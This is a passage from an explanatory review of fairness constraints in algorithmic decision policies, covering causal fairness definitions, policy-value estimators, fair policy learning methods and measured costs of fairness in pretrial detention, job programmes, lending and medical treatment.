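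The college could produce more graduates than that lottery does by admitting the half of each group with the highest test scores, which keeps the number admitted from each group the same. It could then give a few more places to the target group and still have more graduates than under the lottery. The causal constraints forbid both steps because admission would depend on test scores, which race affects. Requiring equal treatment rates would allow the first step.

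Adding a characteristic that race doesn't affect gives the college some freedom, but that freedom may not be useful. If the records also included age, the college could select applicants by age under the path-specific constraint, but it still couldn't use their test scores.

### How strong is the case against causal constraints?

The theorem does not establish how large the loss is. A dominated policy may fall only slightly short of a better one, and in the simulation the loss is dramatic mainly for the lottery. The theorem also applies only to decision makers who care about nothing but graduation and diversity, which excludes anyone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence admission, by whatever route. For that person, the theorem shows that following the principle means giving up some graduation or diversity, but it does not show that the principle is mistaken.

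Silva, defending counterfactual fairness against other critics, argues that the definition constrains predictions and leaves room for other goals when decisions are made. For example, a college could rank applicants by a counterfactually fair prediction of success and then set a minimum intake from some background. This only partly answers the theorem. If the college admits everyone whose fair prediction exceeds a fixed number, its decisions are also counterfactually fair, so the theorem applies. The theorem may not apply if the college adds an intake target, but its decisions may then no longer be counterfactually fair.

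Silva also argues that the outcome itself can reflect prejudice. A business owner may be more likely to default because customers are prejudiced, and a bank that refuses the loan makes the owner bear the consequences. He suggests that public funds or tax incentives could share the risk. That would change who pays for the extra defaults but not how many there are, so the measured policy value would still fall.

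*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) keeps the causal approach and the college example, but compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate if the college did not exist. Many undominated policies do perfectly on this measure. But a measure this flexible may be a weak standard. In the original simulation, admission raises every applicant's chance of graduating, so a rule that only protected each group from harm would not exclude any policy.

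Nilforoshan and colleagues would put the preference for diversity into the objective and drop the constraint. This works only if the objective is defensible. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) describes a college that gains from admitting any member of one group and loses from admitting any member of the other, regardless of ability. A constraint that stopped this would have a cost by the usual definition, but the college would lose only the benefit of discriminating. The paper also includes a case in which every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness still seems unfair, so causal constraints are not a reliable remedy.

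### Learning from a fairer population

In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) also bar causal paths, but by changing the distribution from which the agency learns. Their motivating example is a child-welfare hotline, where staff must decide which calls warrant a visit. Race should not affect this decision directly, though it may affect it through facts that really predict abuse. Race also should not affect whether the authorities separate a child from the family.

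The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how strongly race affects decisions and outcomes along the barred paths.
2. Find the distribution closest to the real one in which those effects are zero, or within a tolerance. Nabi and colleagues call this a "fair world".
3. Learn the policy with the highest value in that world, with no further restriction on the policy.

New callers still come from the real world, so the policy can't use their actual race, or the facts through which race is allowed to have an influence, because both follow the real world's distribution rather than the fair world's. It has to average over them or replace them with values drawn from the fair world, which discards information that the fairness definition allows. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting more parts of the distribution keeps the fair world closer to the real one but leaves the policy with less information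 about each person. Some of the lost value then comes from the method rather than from the fairness constraint.

In a test of the approach on simulated data with two decisions per person, the expected outcome was 7.22 under the unrestricted policy and 6.10 under the fair one. With a second learning method, it was 7.62 and 6.27. The decisions already in the data had an average outcome of 4.82, so with either method, the fair policy's improvement over them was only slightly more than half as large as the unrestricted policy's.

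Whether that is a cost of fairness depends on where the values come from. The definition compares two policies in one population. If an analyst scores the unrestricted policy in the real world and the fair policy in the fair world, the difference is

V_real(π_opt) − V_fair(π_fair) = [V_real(π_opt) − V_real(π_fair)] + [V_real(π_fair) − V_fair(π_fair)].

Only the first bracket is a loss from choosing the fair policy. The second is the difference in the same policy's value between two populations, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose a fair policy costs $125 per head in the real job-training population, and the fair world differs only in that members of B earn $1,000 more with or without the course. Average earnings are then $500 higher in the fair world under any policy, so the fair policy appears to gain $375 per head. The proof that fairness can't have a negative cost doesn't apply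 here, because the two policies are no longer evaluated in the same population.

Nabi and colleagues describe their simulated figures as population-level responses but do not specify in the main text which population they used for the fair policies. This makes the drop of 15 to 18 percent hard to compare with losses in other studies.

Their second application uses records of 5,278 defendants who had scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The results depend heavily on the objective, which assigns a value of 1 to releasing someone who does not reoffend, −1 to jailing anyone, and −θ to releasing someone who reoffends. With known risks and no fairness constraint, the best policy would jail people whose risk exceeds 2/(1 + θ), which is 67% when θ is 2 and 50% when θ is 3. For θ between 2 and 3, the fair and unrestricted policies differed, and both jailed fewer people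 than the scores implied. Above 3, both jailed more. For most values of θ, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in jailing without closing it, partly because the researchers chose to let race influence decisions through prior convictions.

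## How are the fair policy and its cost estimated from data?

Most of the costs so far were calculated as if the treatment effects were known. A real agency has only records of past decisions. It must use them to estimate the value of untried policies, learn a fair policy, and work out how much value the fairness constraint takes away.

### Three estimators of policy value

Suppose the records show each person's characteristics X, the decision T (1 for treatment, 0 for none) and the outcome Y. Frauen and colleagues use three standard estimators, which draw on two ingredients:

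- The outcome models μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) predict the average outcome with and without treatment for people with characteristics x.
- The propensity score e(x) is the probability that such people received the treatment in the past.

The outcome-model estimator, also called the direct method, predicts what would happen to each person under the policy:

V_OM = average of π(X) μ₁(X) + (1 − π(X)) μ₀(X).

Inverse propensity weighting uses recorded outcomes instead of predictions:

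V_IPW = average of w Y,

where the weight w is π(X)/e(X) for a treated person and (1 − π(X))/(1 − e(X)) for an untreated one. A person whose decision was rare among similar people gets a large weight, to stand in for the others.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors:

V_DR = average of π(X) μ₁(X) + (1 − π(X)) μ₀(X) + w (Y − μ_T(X)).

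Suppose ten people apply for job training, and the agency wants to know the value of treating everyone, measured by average later earnings. Five applicants had low prior earnings. Four of them got a place, and each later earned $12,000. The other five had high prior earnings. Only one of them got a place, and that person later earned $20,000. If these outcomes are typical of each group, treating everyone would lead to average earnings of $16,000. The average among the five treated people is only $13,600, because four of them had low prior earnings.

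Weighting corrects this. Each treated low earner has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the treated high earner has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. In thousands of dollars, the weighted total is 4 × 1.25 × 12 + 5 × 20 = 160, or 16 per applicant.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts $14,000 for everyone with a place. The doubly robust estimator adds the weighted errors, which in thousands of dollars are 4 × 1.25 × (−2) + 5 × 6 = 20, or $2,000 per applicant. This raises the estimate to the correct $16,000. If the agency instead has a correct outcome model but wrongly sets every propensity score to 50%, the prediction errors are all zero and the estimate is still correct.

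| | Outcome model | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ingredients right | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Outcome model wrong | $14,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Propensity scores wrong | $16,000 | $13,600 | $16,000 |
| Both wrong | $14,000 | $13,600 | $13,600 |

To estimate one group's value, the analyst takes the same averages over that group's members.

### What the estimators assume

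All three estimators need past decisions to be as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. This fails if, for example, caseworkers favored motivated applicants for the course but the records don't include motivation, since those applicants might have earned more anyway. If caseworkers did this in only one group, the data would show a difference in treatment effects between groups that doesn't exist, and the estimated cost of fairness would be wrong.

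Bearth and colleagues faced a related problem with Swiss unemployment records. People with good prospects often find work before a caseworker assigns them to a programme, which makes the group without a programme look stronger. The researchers therefore predicted when each person in that group would have started one, and kept only those still unemployed on that date.

The estimators also need *overlap*, meaning that everyone had some chance of each treatment. A lottery with known odds satisfies both conditions.

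If the sensitive attribute influenced past decisions, the outcome models and propensity scores should include it, even when the new policy is not allowed to use it. Bearth and colleagues, for example, use all characteristics to estimate the value of each programme for each person, but a much shorter list to assign people to programmes.

### Penalties and constraints

The most direct way to learn a fair policy is the penalty mentioned earlier, which puts a price λ on disparity. With data, the learner maximises

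V̂(π) − λ D̂(π),

where the hats mark estimates from the sample. For equal treatment rates, D̂ depends only on people's characteristics and groups, so it tends to be fairly precise. For value fairness, it is a gap between two estimated group values and contains the errors of both.

No particular λ guarantees a particular gap, so the analyst has to try several. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, instead set a limit on the estimated disparity. They measure disparity as the square root of the sum of squared differences between each group's treatment rate and the overall rate, so a limit of 0.05 lets the rates of two equally large groups differ by about 7 percentage points.

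Zhou (2023), in *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, solves the constrained problem as a game between two players. One picks the best policy given the current penalties for violating the constraints, and the other raises the penalties for the constraints that policy violates. After enough rounds, the average of the policies played comes close to the solution. This average is a random mixture of policies, which the agency may find hard to explain to applicants.

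Both approaches control the disparity in the training sample, which may differ from the disparity in the population.

### Hiding the sensitive attribute

FairPol, the method of Frauen and colleagues, removes information about the sensitive attribute before it learns a policy. One neural network compresses the other characteristics into a representation Φ(X). Two more networks predict the outcome and the sensitive attribute from Φ(X). Training adjusts the representation so that the networks can predict the outcome well but not the sensitive attribute. A final network then learns a policy that depends only on Φ(X).

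If Φ(X) is independent of the attribute, every policy based on it has equal treatment rates, so the agency can change its objective without retraining Φ. But the agency will use only one policy, and making all the others fair too can discard useful information. Frauen and colleagues also train the representation to predict outcomes, not treatment effects. Characteristics that predict earnings well may be poor predictors of who gains from a course, so the compression may discard the information most useful for choosing whom to treat and add to the measured cost.

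Training achieves only approximate independence, and some disparity remained even in their simulated data.

Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, learn the representation and the policy together, and allow more than two treatments. They measure disparity as

½ Σ_k | P(treatment k | group 1) − P(treatment k | group 0) |,

which is the smallest share of one group whose treatments would have to change to match the other group's mix. A policy network learns which treatment to recommend, while an adversary tries to guess each person's group from the network's last hidden layer. The training objective rewards good treatment choices and penalises anything that helps the adversary.

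Chen and colleagues prove that at the global optimum of the contest with the adversary, the hidden layer has the same distribution in both groups, so the decisions are independent of the group. Training may well not reach that optimum, because the full objective also rewards treatment value, which can pull the network away from it. Adversarial training is also unstable, and in one data set a heavier weight on the adversary eventually made the disparity worse. In their experiments, the adversary was a linear classifier, which can miss differences that a more flexible one would find.

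As a safeguard, they penalise the covariance between the group and the network's output scores. This pushes the groups' average scores together, but groups with equal averages can still have different treatment rates. Suppose half of group A scores +1 and half −1, while a tenth of group B scores +9 and the rest −1. Both averages are zero, but a policy that treats everyone with a positive score treats 50% of group A and 10% of group B.

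### Transforming the data and then fitting a tree

Bearth and colleagues replace each characteristic with the person's rank within their own group. A woman at the 30th percentile of women's earnings then has the same value as a man at the 30th percentile of men's. They can fit an ordinary policy tree to the ranks and translate it back into earnings thresholds for each group. When many people share the same value, such as having a degree, the method breaks ties at random, so the final tree may send, say, 80% of the people at a threshold down one branch and 20% down the other.

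With one characteristic, this makes treatment independent of the group, apart from sampling error. With several, each characteristic becomes independent of the group, but combinations of them can still depend on it. Suppose half the men and half the women have a degree, and the graduates are the higher-earning half of the men but the lower-earning half of the women. A tree that treats graduates who earn more than the median for their sex then treats half the men and no women, even though each characteristic alone is independent of sex.

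Bearth and colleagues chose this simpler adjustment because the joint distribution of many characteristics is hard to estimate. They recommend testing the resulting assignments for independence, and they still found some dependence in their main analysis. They also try adjusting the estimated values of the programmes instead of the characteristics. This keeps the tree easy to read but gives little guarantee of fairness, since the tree can still split on characteristics that differ between groups.

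A weighted average of the original and adjusted characteristics gives a partial correction. Varying the weight shows the trade-off between value and fairness, but the analyst can't know in advance how much disparity a given weight will produce.

### Measuring the cost

A sound measurement keeps the data for learning separate from the data for evaluation:

1. Split the sample. Bearth and colleagues used 40% to train the model behind their scores, 40% to learn policies and 20% to evaluate them.
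2. Estimate the outcome models and propensity scores. With less data, *cross-fitting* is an alternative to a separate sample: divide the data into folds and make the predictions for each fold with models trained on the others. Otherwise a flexible model may partly memorise the outcomes it is supposed to predict.
3. Learn the unrestricted policy.
4. Learn fair policies at several tolerances, with the same policy class, the same estimates and the same effort at tuning.
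5. Evaluate all the policies on the same held-out people.
6. Report the difference in value between the unrestricted policy and each fair one, and each policy's remaining disparity, with confidence intervals for both.

The comparison in step 6 should be paired. Give each held-out person a doubly robust score for the effect of treatment,

Γ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + T (Y − μ₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − e(X)).

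The estimated difference between the learned policies is then

average of Γ × (π̂_opt(X) − π̂_fair(X)).

Anyone who gets the same decision from both policies contributes exactly zero, so noise in their outcomes drops out.

The gain in precision can be large. Suppose a lottery gave half the applicants a place, earnings vary around their predicted values with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the evaluation sample has 10,000 people. If the two policies make different decisions for a share q of these people, the standard error of the paired difference is about $200 × √q. In the job-training example, requiring equal treatment rates changes the decision for a quarter of the population, so the standard error is $100. An analyst who treated the two value estimates as independent would get $200.

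Even the paired comparison may not be precise enough. The true cost in that example was $125 per person, and an estimate of exactly $125 would have a 95% interval from about −$71 to $321. The agency would need roughly 40,000 people in the evaluation sample alone to exclude zero comfortably.

Repeating the analysis doesn't solve this problem. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and reported the standard error across runs. That error shrinks with more runs, but the data still contain the same people, so it can't measure how much the results would change in a new sample.

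Evaluation can also go wrong if it relies only on the predictions used to select the policy. If an outcome model overestimates the benefit of computer courses for older men, the learned policy assigns older men to those courses, and the same model then overestimates the policy's value. Evaluating the policy on held-out people helps only if the calculation uses their recorded outcomes, as the doubly robust score does.

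### Why a fair policy can look better than an unfair one

Let R_opt and R_fair be the value lost through learning by the unrestricted and the fair policy, each compared with its own optimum. Then

V(π̂_opt) = V(π_opt) − R_opt and V(π̂_fair) = V(π_fair) − R_fair.

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = cost of fairness − R_opt + R_fair,

plus whatever error the evaluation sample adds.

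Suppose the true cost of fairness is $125, the learned unrestricted policy is worth $300 less than the best unrestricted policy, and the learned fair policy is worth $100 less than the best fair policy. The measured gap is then 125 − 300 + 100 = −$75. The fair policy is the better of the two that the agency has learned. But the cost of fairness is still $125, and the best unrestricted policy would be worth $225 more than the learned fair one.

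The unrestricted learner could have chosen the fair policy, which belongs to the same class. So if the true gap between the learned policies is −$75, the unrestricted one falls at least $75 short of the best policy in that class.

The measured gap can also overstate the cost of fairness. If adversarial training works badly and the fair policy falls $400 short while the unrestricted one falls $100 short, the measured gap is $425, more than three times the true cost of $125.

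The measured cost of fairness depends on which rule the fair one is compared with. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of data from a stroke trial, the fair rule scored higher than all the rules learned without a fairness method, but most of those rules came from different kinds of model. The fair rule's value was less than 1% lower than that of the same network without its fairness components.

Theoretical bounds on regret can't simply fill in the missing terms because, as Opocher stresses, they concern the average sample, whereas R_opt and R_fair are the losses of two particular policies. Repeating the learning step with half the training data is more informative. If the gap changes a lot, learning error probably accounts for much of it. Simulations can separate the terms exactly, because the researcher knows the true effects. Frauen and colleagues did this for equal treatment rates, and FairPol's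 value came within 0.02 of the best fair policy's.

Evaluating policies on the training data creates the opposite bias. Suppose a course has no effect on anyone, but by chance the sample shows a benefit of $200 in group A and a loss of $200 in an equally large group B. The unrestricted policy treats only A, for an apparent gain of $100 per head. Any policy that treats both groups at the same rate has an apparent gain of zero. The estimated cost of fairness is therefore $100 per head, although the true cost is zero.

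This is a form of the *winner's curse*, in which chance has probably favored whichever option looks best in a sample. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) examines the trade-off between a policy's expected effect and the variance of its estimate. The efficient policies range from the one that produced the data to the one with the highest expected effect.

### Fairness that disappears in new data

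The winner's curse affects disparity too. A learner that searches thousands of policies for one with equal rates across groups tends to pick one whose rates are equal in the sample partly by luck and differ more in new data.

The remaining disparity also changes the measured cost. In the job-training example, a policy that leaves a gap of 10 percentage points costs $80 per head, while exact equality costs $125. If researchers aimed for equality but their learned policy left such a gap, they would understate the cost by $45 per head, even with perfect estimates of value. In the formula for the measured gap, R_fair would be negative, because the learned policy has a higher value than any policy that meets the constraint.

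An agency can allow for estimation error by aiming for a gap below its limit. If the estimated gap has a standard error of 2 percentage points and the agency wants to be about 95% sure that the true gap is at most 5 points, it should aim for an estimated gap of no more than 1.7 points. A policy chosen from many candidates needs a wider margin or a check on fresh data. The margin reduces the policy's value somewhat, and this loss is due to uncertainty about the gap rather than to fairness itself. Zhou proposes a two-stage procedure designed to satisfy the constraints in new data while being less conservative.

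Estimation is harder when a group is small. Suppose a policy treats exactly half of each group in the population. With 1,000 people from each group in the evaluation sample, the measured gap will usually be within 4 percentage points of zero. With 1,000 from one group and 100 from the other, it can reach 10. A statistically insignificant disparity is therefore weak evidence of fairness when a group is small, while even a trivial disparity can be significant in a very large sample. The estimated gap and its confidence interval are more useful than the test result.

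Group values are even harder to estimate than treatment rates because they also depend on noisy outcomes. Frauen and colleagues derive bounds on how far the true objective can fall below its estimate. When the objective penalises the gap in values between groups, the main error term contains the factor (2 + ν)/ν, where ν is the smallest group's share of the population. This factor is 5 for two equal groups and 21 if the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population. The bounds are worst-case, so the actual errors may be much smaller.

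### When past practice leaves gaps in the data

If only one high earner in 50 got a place in the past, that person's outcome has a weight of 50 in the estimated value of treating high earners. If none did, both estimators that use weights divide by zero. The outcome model still gives an estimate, but only by extrapolating from other people.

Fairness constraints can make this problem worse, because they often require treating people who rarely received treatment in the past. The value of the fair policy may then be much less certain than that of the unrestricted policy.

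One remedy is to drop people with extreme propensity scores. Bearth and colleagues dropped between 7.6% and 9.8% of each part of their sample, after restricting the study to German-speaking cantons because overlap was poor elsewhere. The results then apply only to the people who remain. If most of the dropped people belong to one group, the treatment rates and the cost of fairness may be quite different in the full population.

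Zhao and colleagues change the policy class to avoid dividing by small probabilities. Their policies multiply each person's existing odds of treatment by a chosen factor. With a factor of 3, a 10% chance of treatment becomes 25%, but a chance of zero stays at zero. If past practice never treated certain members of a disadvantaged group, no policy in this class can treat them, and equalizing treatment rates may require treating fewer people in the other group.

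### People who decline the treatment

An agency can usually offer a place on a course but can't make anyone attend. If it offers places to half of each group, the groups may accept at different rates. With 80% of offers accepted in A but only 40% in B, the agency trains 40% of A and 20% of B. Zhou therefore considers parity in take-up as well as in offers.

Suppose nobody can attend without an offer, and let q(x) be the probability that a person with characteristics x accepts one. The offer is worth q(x) τ(x) on average, provided that people who accept and people who decline would benefit equally if their records are the same. The earlier multiplier argument then leads to different rules for the two kinds of parity, each with its own λ:

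| Constraint | Offer to a member of A if | Offer to a member of B if |
|---|---|---|
| Equal offer rates | q(x) τ(x) > λ/p_A | q(x) τ(x) > −λ/p_B |
| Equal take-up | τ(x) > λ/p_A | τ(x) > −λ/p_B |

Requiring equal offer rates creates a loophole. If a member of B would lose $500 by attending but has only a one-in-ten chance of accepting, an offer to them costs $50 on average, yet it counts as much towards parity as an offer to someone who is certain to attend. The cheapest fair policy may therefore offer B's extra places to people who will probably decline them. The estimated cost of fairness could then be very low even though the policy hardly changed who was trained. Requiring equal take-up closes the loophole because declined offers no longer count.

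To estimate these policies, Zhou assumes that an offer affects the outcome only by changing whether the person takes the treatment, and that people will respond to offers under the new policy as they did before. The second assumption is doubtful if the agency makes large changes, or if people in B declined past offers because they distrusted the agency.

Overlap can also fail here. When a risk score fully determined past recommendations, nobody knows how similar people would have responded to a different recommendation. Zhou then sets limits on the unknown response, for instance by assuming that a recommendation can only make treatment more likely. Zhou chooses the policy with the best worst-case value within those limits.

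### Confidence regions for the frontier

A plot of value against disparity at several tolerances shows an estimated frontier, and every point on it is uncertain. Most recent work on this uncertainty is about prediction, where the frontier trades off accuracy, rather than policy value, against disparity.

*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) constructs confidence intervals for the smallest disparity a model can have at each level of accuracy. If a model's disparity lies above the interval, a fairer model with at least the same accuracy probably exists. A model with that accuracy probably cannot achieve a disparity below the interval.

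*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) estimates the whole frontier between each group's accuracy and the gap between groups. It also estimates how far a given algorithm is from the fairest point on that frontier.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, ask how close a model learned from limited data can get to a chosen point on that frontier. They find that estimation error can raise one group's prediction error and lower the other's, even when the weighted total barely changes. The learned model may therefore favour a different group than the planner intended. Their bound on the distance from the frontier holds at all points at once and includes a term for each group that depends on the inverse square root of its sample size. With 9,000 people from one group and 1,000 from the other, the smaller group's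 term is three times as large. They recommend sampling the groups more evenly if the groups differ greatly and the planner doesn't already know how their characteristics are distributed.

Lenders and courts see outcomes only for some people, such as the applicants who received a loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops an estimator and a test for a less discriminatory alternative in this setting. Both require overlap and no hidden reasons for the missing outcomes.

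For yes-or-no outcomes, Liu and colleagues also show what can be learned when the reasons are unknown. They assume that the lender's current decision was correct wherever the outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favorable to the current rule. If another rule still makes fewer errors in both groups, with no larger gap in approval rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes were. They are still working on a finite-sample version of this check and on the software.

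*Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025) derives confidence intervals for the value of a learned policy and tests that value against benchmarks such as treating everyone. It applies these methods to a job-training programme with the same $774 cost per person as in the study described at the start.

An agency can build a simple confidence region for value and fairness from its own held-out results. With five tolerances, it reports ten intervals, one for the cost and one for the disparity at each tolerance. If each interval has 99.5% coverage, all ten contain their true values simultaneously at least 95% of the time. The region describes only the policies that the agency has learned. The true frontier may offer more value at the same disparity, and the agency can't learn how much more from additional evaluation data alone.

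## How large are the costs that studies have measured?

Measured costs range from almost nothing in Swiss job programmes to more than a third of a lender's profit. The studies use different units, such as violent crimes and months of employment, and several give no margin of error.

### Pretrial detention in Broward County

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues made one of the early estimates using records of 3,377 black and white defendants with COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. They measured violence by whether a defendant was arrested for a violent crime within two years. The sample includes only people who either had such an arrest or spent at least two years out of custody without one, so the researchers could observe the outcome for every defendant.

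They fitted their own risk model without race and set the share of defendants to detain at 30%, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. They searched for the cut-offs that would prevent the most violent crime under each constraint. They fitted the model and chose the cut-offs on 70% of the data, evaluated them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

With one cut-off for everyone, the policy produces the gap mentioned earlier, detaining 39% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who had no later arrest for a violent crime, it detains 31% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. Removing these disparities had the following estimated effects:

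| Constraint | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the single cut-off would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The detention rates imply that about 57% of the sample was black. Cutting the black detention rate from 39% to 30% therefore releases about 5% of all defendants, or about 170 people. The policy replaces them with an equal number of lower-risk white defendants. These white defendants make up 17% of the detainees, as in the table.

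The 9% increase is measured against the violent crimes that released defendants commit under the single cut-off, not the crimes that detention prevents. Suppose 10% of released defendants commit a violent crime under that cut-off. Of every 100 defendants, 70 are released and 7 of them commit one. Equal detention rates raise the number of violent crimes from 7 to 7.63. The 30 detentions then prevent 0.63 fewer crimes, so the share of detainees who would have committed one if released falls by about 2 percentage points. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give no standard errors for any of the increases.

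### Public programmes with few places

Much smaller losses came from four programmes that Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined. Each has to pick a limited number of cases:

- Johnson County, Kansas, can offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The groups are white and non-white residents.
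- San Jose, California, can't inspect all its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. The groups are richer and poorer neighbourhoods.
- El Salvador wants to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out, from about 300,000 in one state. The groups are students who are old for their school year and everyone else.
- An American crowdfunding site for teachers could help 1,000 requests that might otherwise miss their target. The groups are poorer and richer schools. The researchers devised this case themselves from public data.

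The constraint was equal recall, meaning that the programme reaches the same share of cases in need in each group. The value measure was precision, the share of chosen cases that are in need. Before any adjustment, recall in the Kansas programme was 50% higher for white people, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each group using one set of cases, then tested the cut-offs on a later set, as an agency would have to.

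The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities and changed precision by less than one percentage point in every programme (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). In the Kansas programme, one point of precision is five people out of 500. About 12% of the eligible population returned to jail within the year, and the rate among the people the model chose was more than four times as high, so a loss of five would be about 2% of the people correctly chosen.

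High p-values don't prove that the loss is zero, especially when there are few time periods to compare. Measuring the loss by precision assumes that outreach is equally useful to everyone who would otherwise go back to jail. If it helps some of them much more than others, the true loss could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was low because places were scarce. With few places, the cut-off is high, and the people just below it are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it. The researchers expect larger losses in programmes with more places, or where the records predict need much less well in one group. But when they varied the number of places in the Kansas programme, the adjustment made essentially no difference to precision at any number they tried, so their data give the scarcity explanation little support.

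### Lending

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) measures the cost in profit. It compares applicants under 25 with older ones in seven credit data sets, and tests eight methods of making a scoring model fairer. A repaid loan earns about 27 cents of interest per euro lent. After a default, the lender loses nothing with probability 55%, the whole amount with probability 10%, and part of it otherwise.

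Reducing the gap in error rates between the age groups to below 0.2 lowered profit by less than one cent per euro lent, or 4.91% on average. Removing the gap completely cost more than 35% of profit. The loss also depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Change in profit | Improvement in error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover (penalises dependence on age during training) | −4% | 9% |
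| Reweighing (changes the weight of each training case) | −23% | 61% |
| Reject option classification (changes decisions in uncertain cases) | −31% | 75% |
| Equalized odds processor (adjusts a finished model's decisions) | −60% | −11% |

The last method reduced profit by 60% and widened the gap between the error rates. This loss is a poor guide to the cost of fairness because the method doesn't work well on these data.

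Even the 4.91% should be read with caution, because the researchers drew their frontier through the models that performed best on the test data, some of which were probably lucky. Their profit formula also double-counts the loss when a lender rejects a good applicant, first as interest not earned and then as an opportunity cost. This can make the percentage losses larger than they would be in a lender's accounts.

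*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026), a newer study of mortgages, reports that requiring equal approval rates for women and men left the model's accuracy unchanged at 71.9%, while requiring equalized odds lowered it to 71.1%. Women and men had similar credit scores and repaid at almost identical rates, 93.1% and 93.2%. Accuracy is a weak measure of value here, though, because a lender that approved everybody would be right about 93% of the time, more often than any of these models, and would also have equal approval rates.

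Fang and colleagues focused on what rejected applicants would have to change to get a loan, such as their income or the size of the loan. Even when men and women were approved at equal rates, rejected women were further from approval than rejected men. Closing more than half of this gap made the lender's standards slightly stricter, which reduced interest income and modestly lowered the risk-adjusted return (interest minus expected losses, divided by a measure of unexpected losses). A second version accounted for how one change affects another, such as how a smaller loan reduces the loan-to-value ratio. It closed more than 90% of the gap but increased the lender's losses from default. The return stayed positive in both cases.

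### Health insurance, job programmes and medical treatment

The studies so far mostly score decisions by whether they pick out the right people, while research on policy learning estimates the effects of the decision itself.

Frauen and colleagues tested FairPol on 3,000 simulated loan applicants, for whom they knew the true optimum with and without action fairness:

| Policy | Everyone | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
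|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted optimum | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Best policy with action fairness | 1.03 | 0.01 | 1.46 |
| FairPol with action fairness and max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Action fairness lowers the value by 0.21, or 17%, and the entire loss falls on the worse-off group. The two groups need different decisions, and a policy that must treat them alike suits the larger one, which makes up roughly 70% of the population.

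Adding max-min fairness restores the worse-off group's value to 0.73 but halves the better-off group's value. The total cost rises to 0.51, or 41%. Frauen and colleagues write that this policy gives the worse-off group more than the unrestricted optimum does, but their figures are 0.73 for this policy and 0.74 for the unrestricted optimum. The unrestricted optimum could use the sensitive attribute, so it already gave each group its best policy. Max-min fairness therefore only undoes the damage that action fairness did to the worse-off group, and in total the better-off group loses more than twice as much as the worse-off group regains.

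The loss was smaller in real data from Oregon, where in 2008 the state offered free health insurance to around 30,000 low-income adults. The aim was to assign insurance in a way that kept medical costs down. The policy's value fell from 0.137 (±0.005) without a fairness constraint to 0.130 (±0.004) under action fairness, a loss of about 5%. This difference of 0.007 is about the size of the margins on the two values, and Frauen and colleagues give no interval for it. The value fell for both sexes, from 0.165 to 0.160 for women and from 0.101 to 0.093 for men. The correlation between a person's sex and the policy's recommendation fell from 0.129 to 0.015.

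In the Swiss unemployment data, Bearth and colleagues measure value as the number of months in work during the 31 months after a programme starts. The groups are Swiss and foreign men and women. They measure disparity with Cramér's V, which is 0 if programme and group are unrelated and 1 if the relationship is perfect.

| Policy | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible policy, unrestricted | 18.174 | 0.097 |
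| Flexible policy, adjusted for fairness | 18.152 | 0.028 |
| Tree that may use sex and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 |
| Tree without sex and nationality | 17.882 | 0.266 |
| Tree adjusted for fairness | 17.882 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.873 | 0 |
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.528 | 0.065 |

Fairness lowers employment under the flexible policy by 0.022 months, less than a day of work over two and a half years. Under the tree, it lowers employment by 0.027 months. Both losses are under 0.2% of total employment, and Bearth and colleagues reasonably describe the cost as low.

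The tree looks worse when the baseline is sending everybody to a computer course. It gains only 0.036 months, and the fairness adjustment removes three quarters of that gain. The flexible policy gains 0.301 months and loses 7% of it to the adjustment. Without standard errors, we can't tell whether the tree's small gain is real.

Outcomes for individuals can also change a lot when the average stays steady. Bearth and colleagues compared the fair tree with the tree that merely ignored sex and nationality. About 5% of people lost from the switch to the fair tree and another 5% gained, typically by one or two months of work. Both groups were older than the people whose prospects stayed the same, and had earned much less before losing their jobs. These gains and losses are estimates, so some of the variation is noise.

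Chen and colleagues tested FairITR on three data sets. The first covers 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a heart catheter to measure heart function. The groups are patients with private insurance and all other patients. The second is a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers and three email strategies, and the groups are customers who had bought women's merchandise and those who had not. The third is a stroke trial with 19,435 patients and four combinations of aspirin and heparin, and the groups are patients in richer and poorer countries.

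| Data set | Highest value without a fairness method | Disparity | FairITR's value | Disparity |
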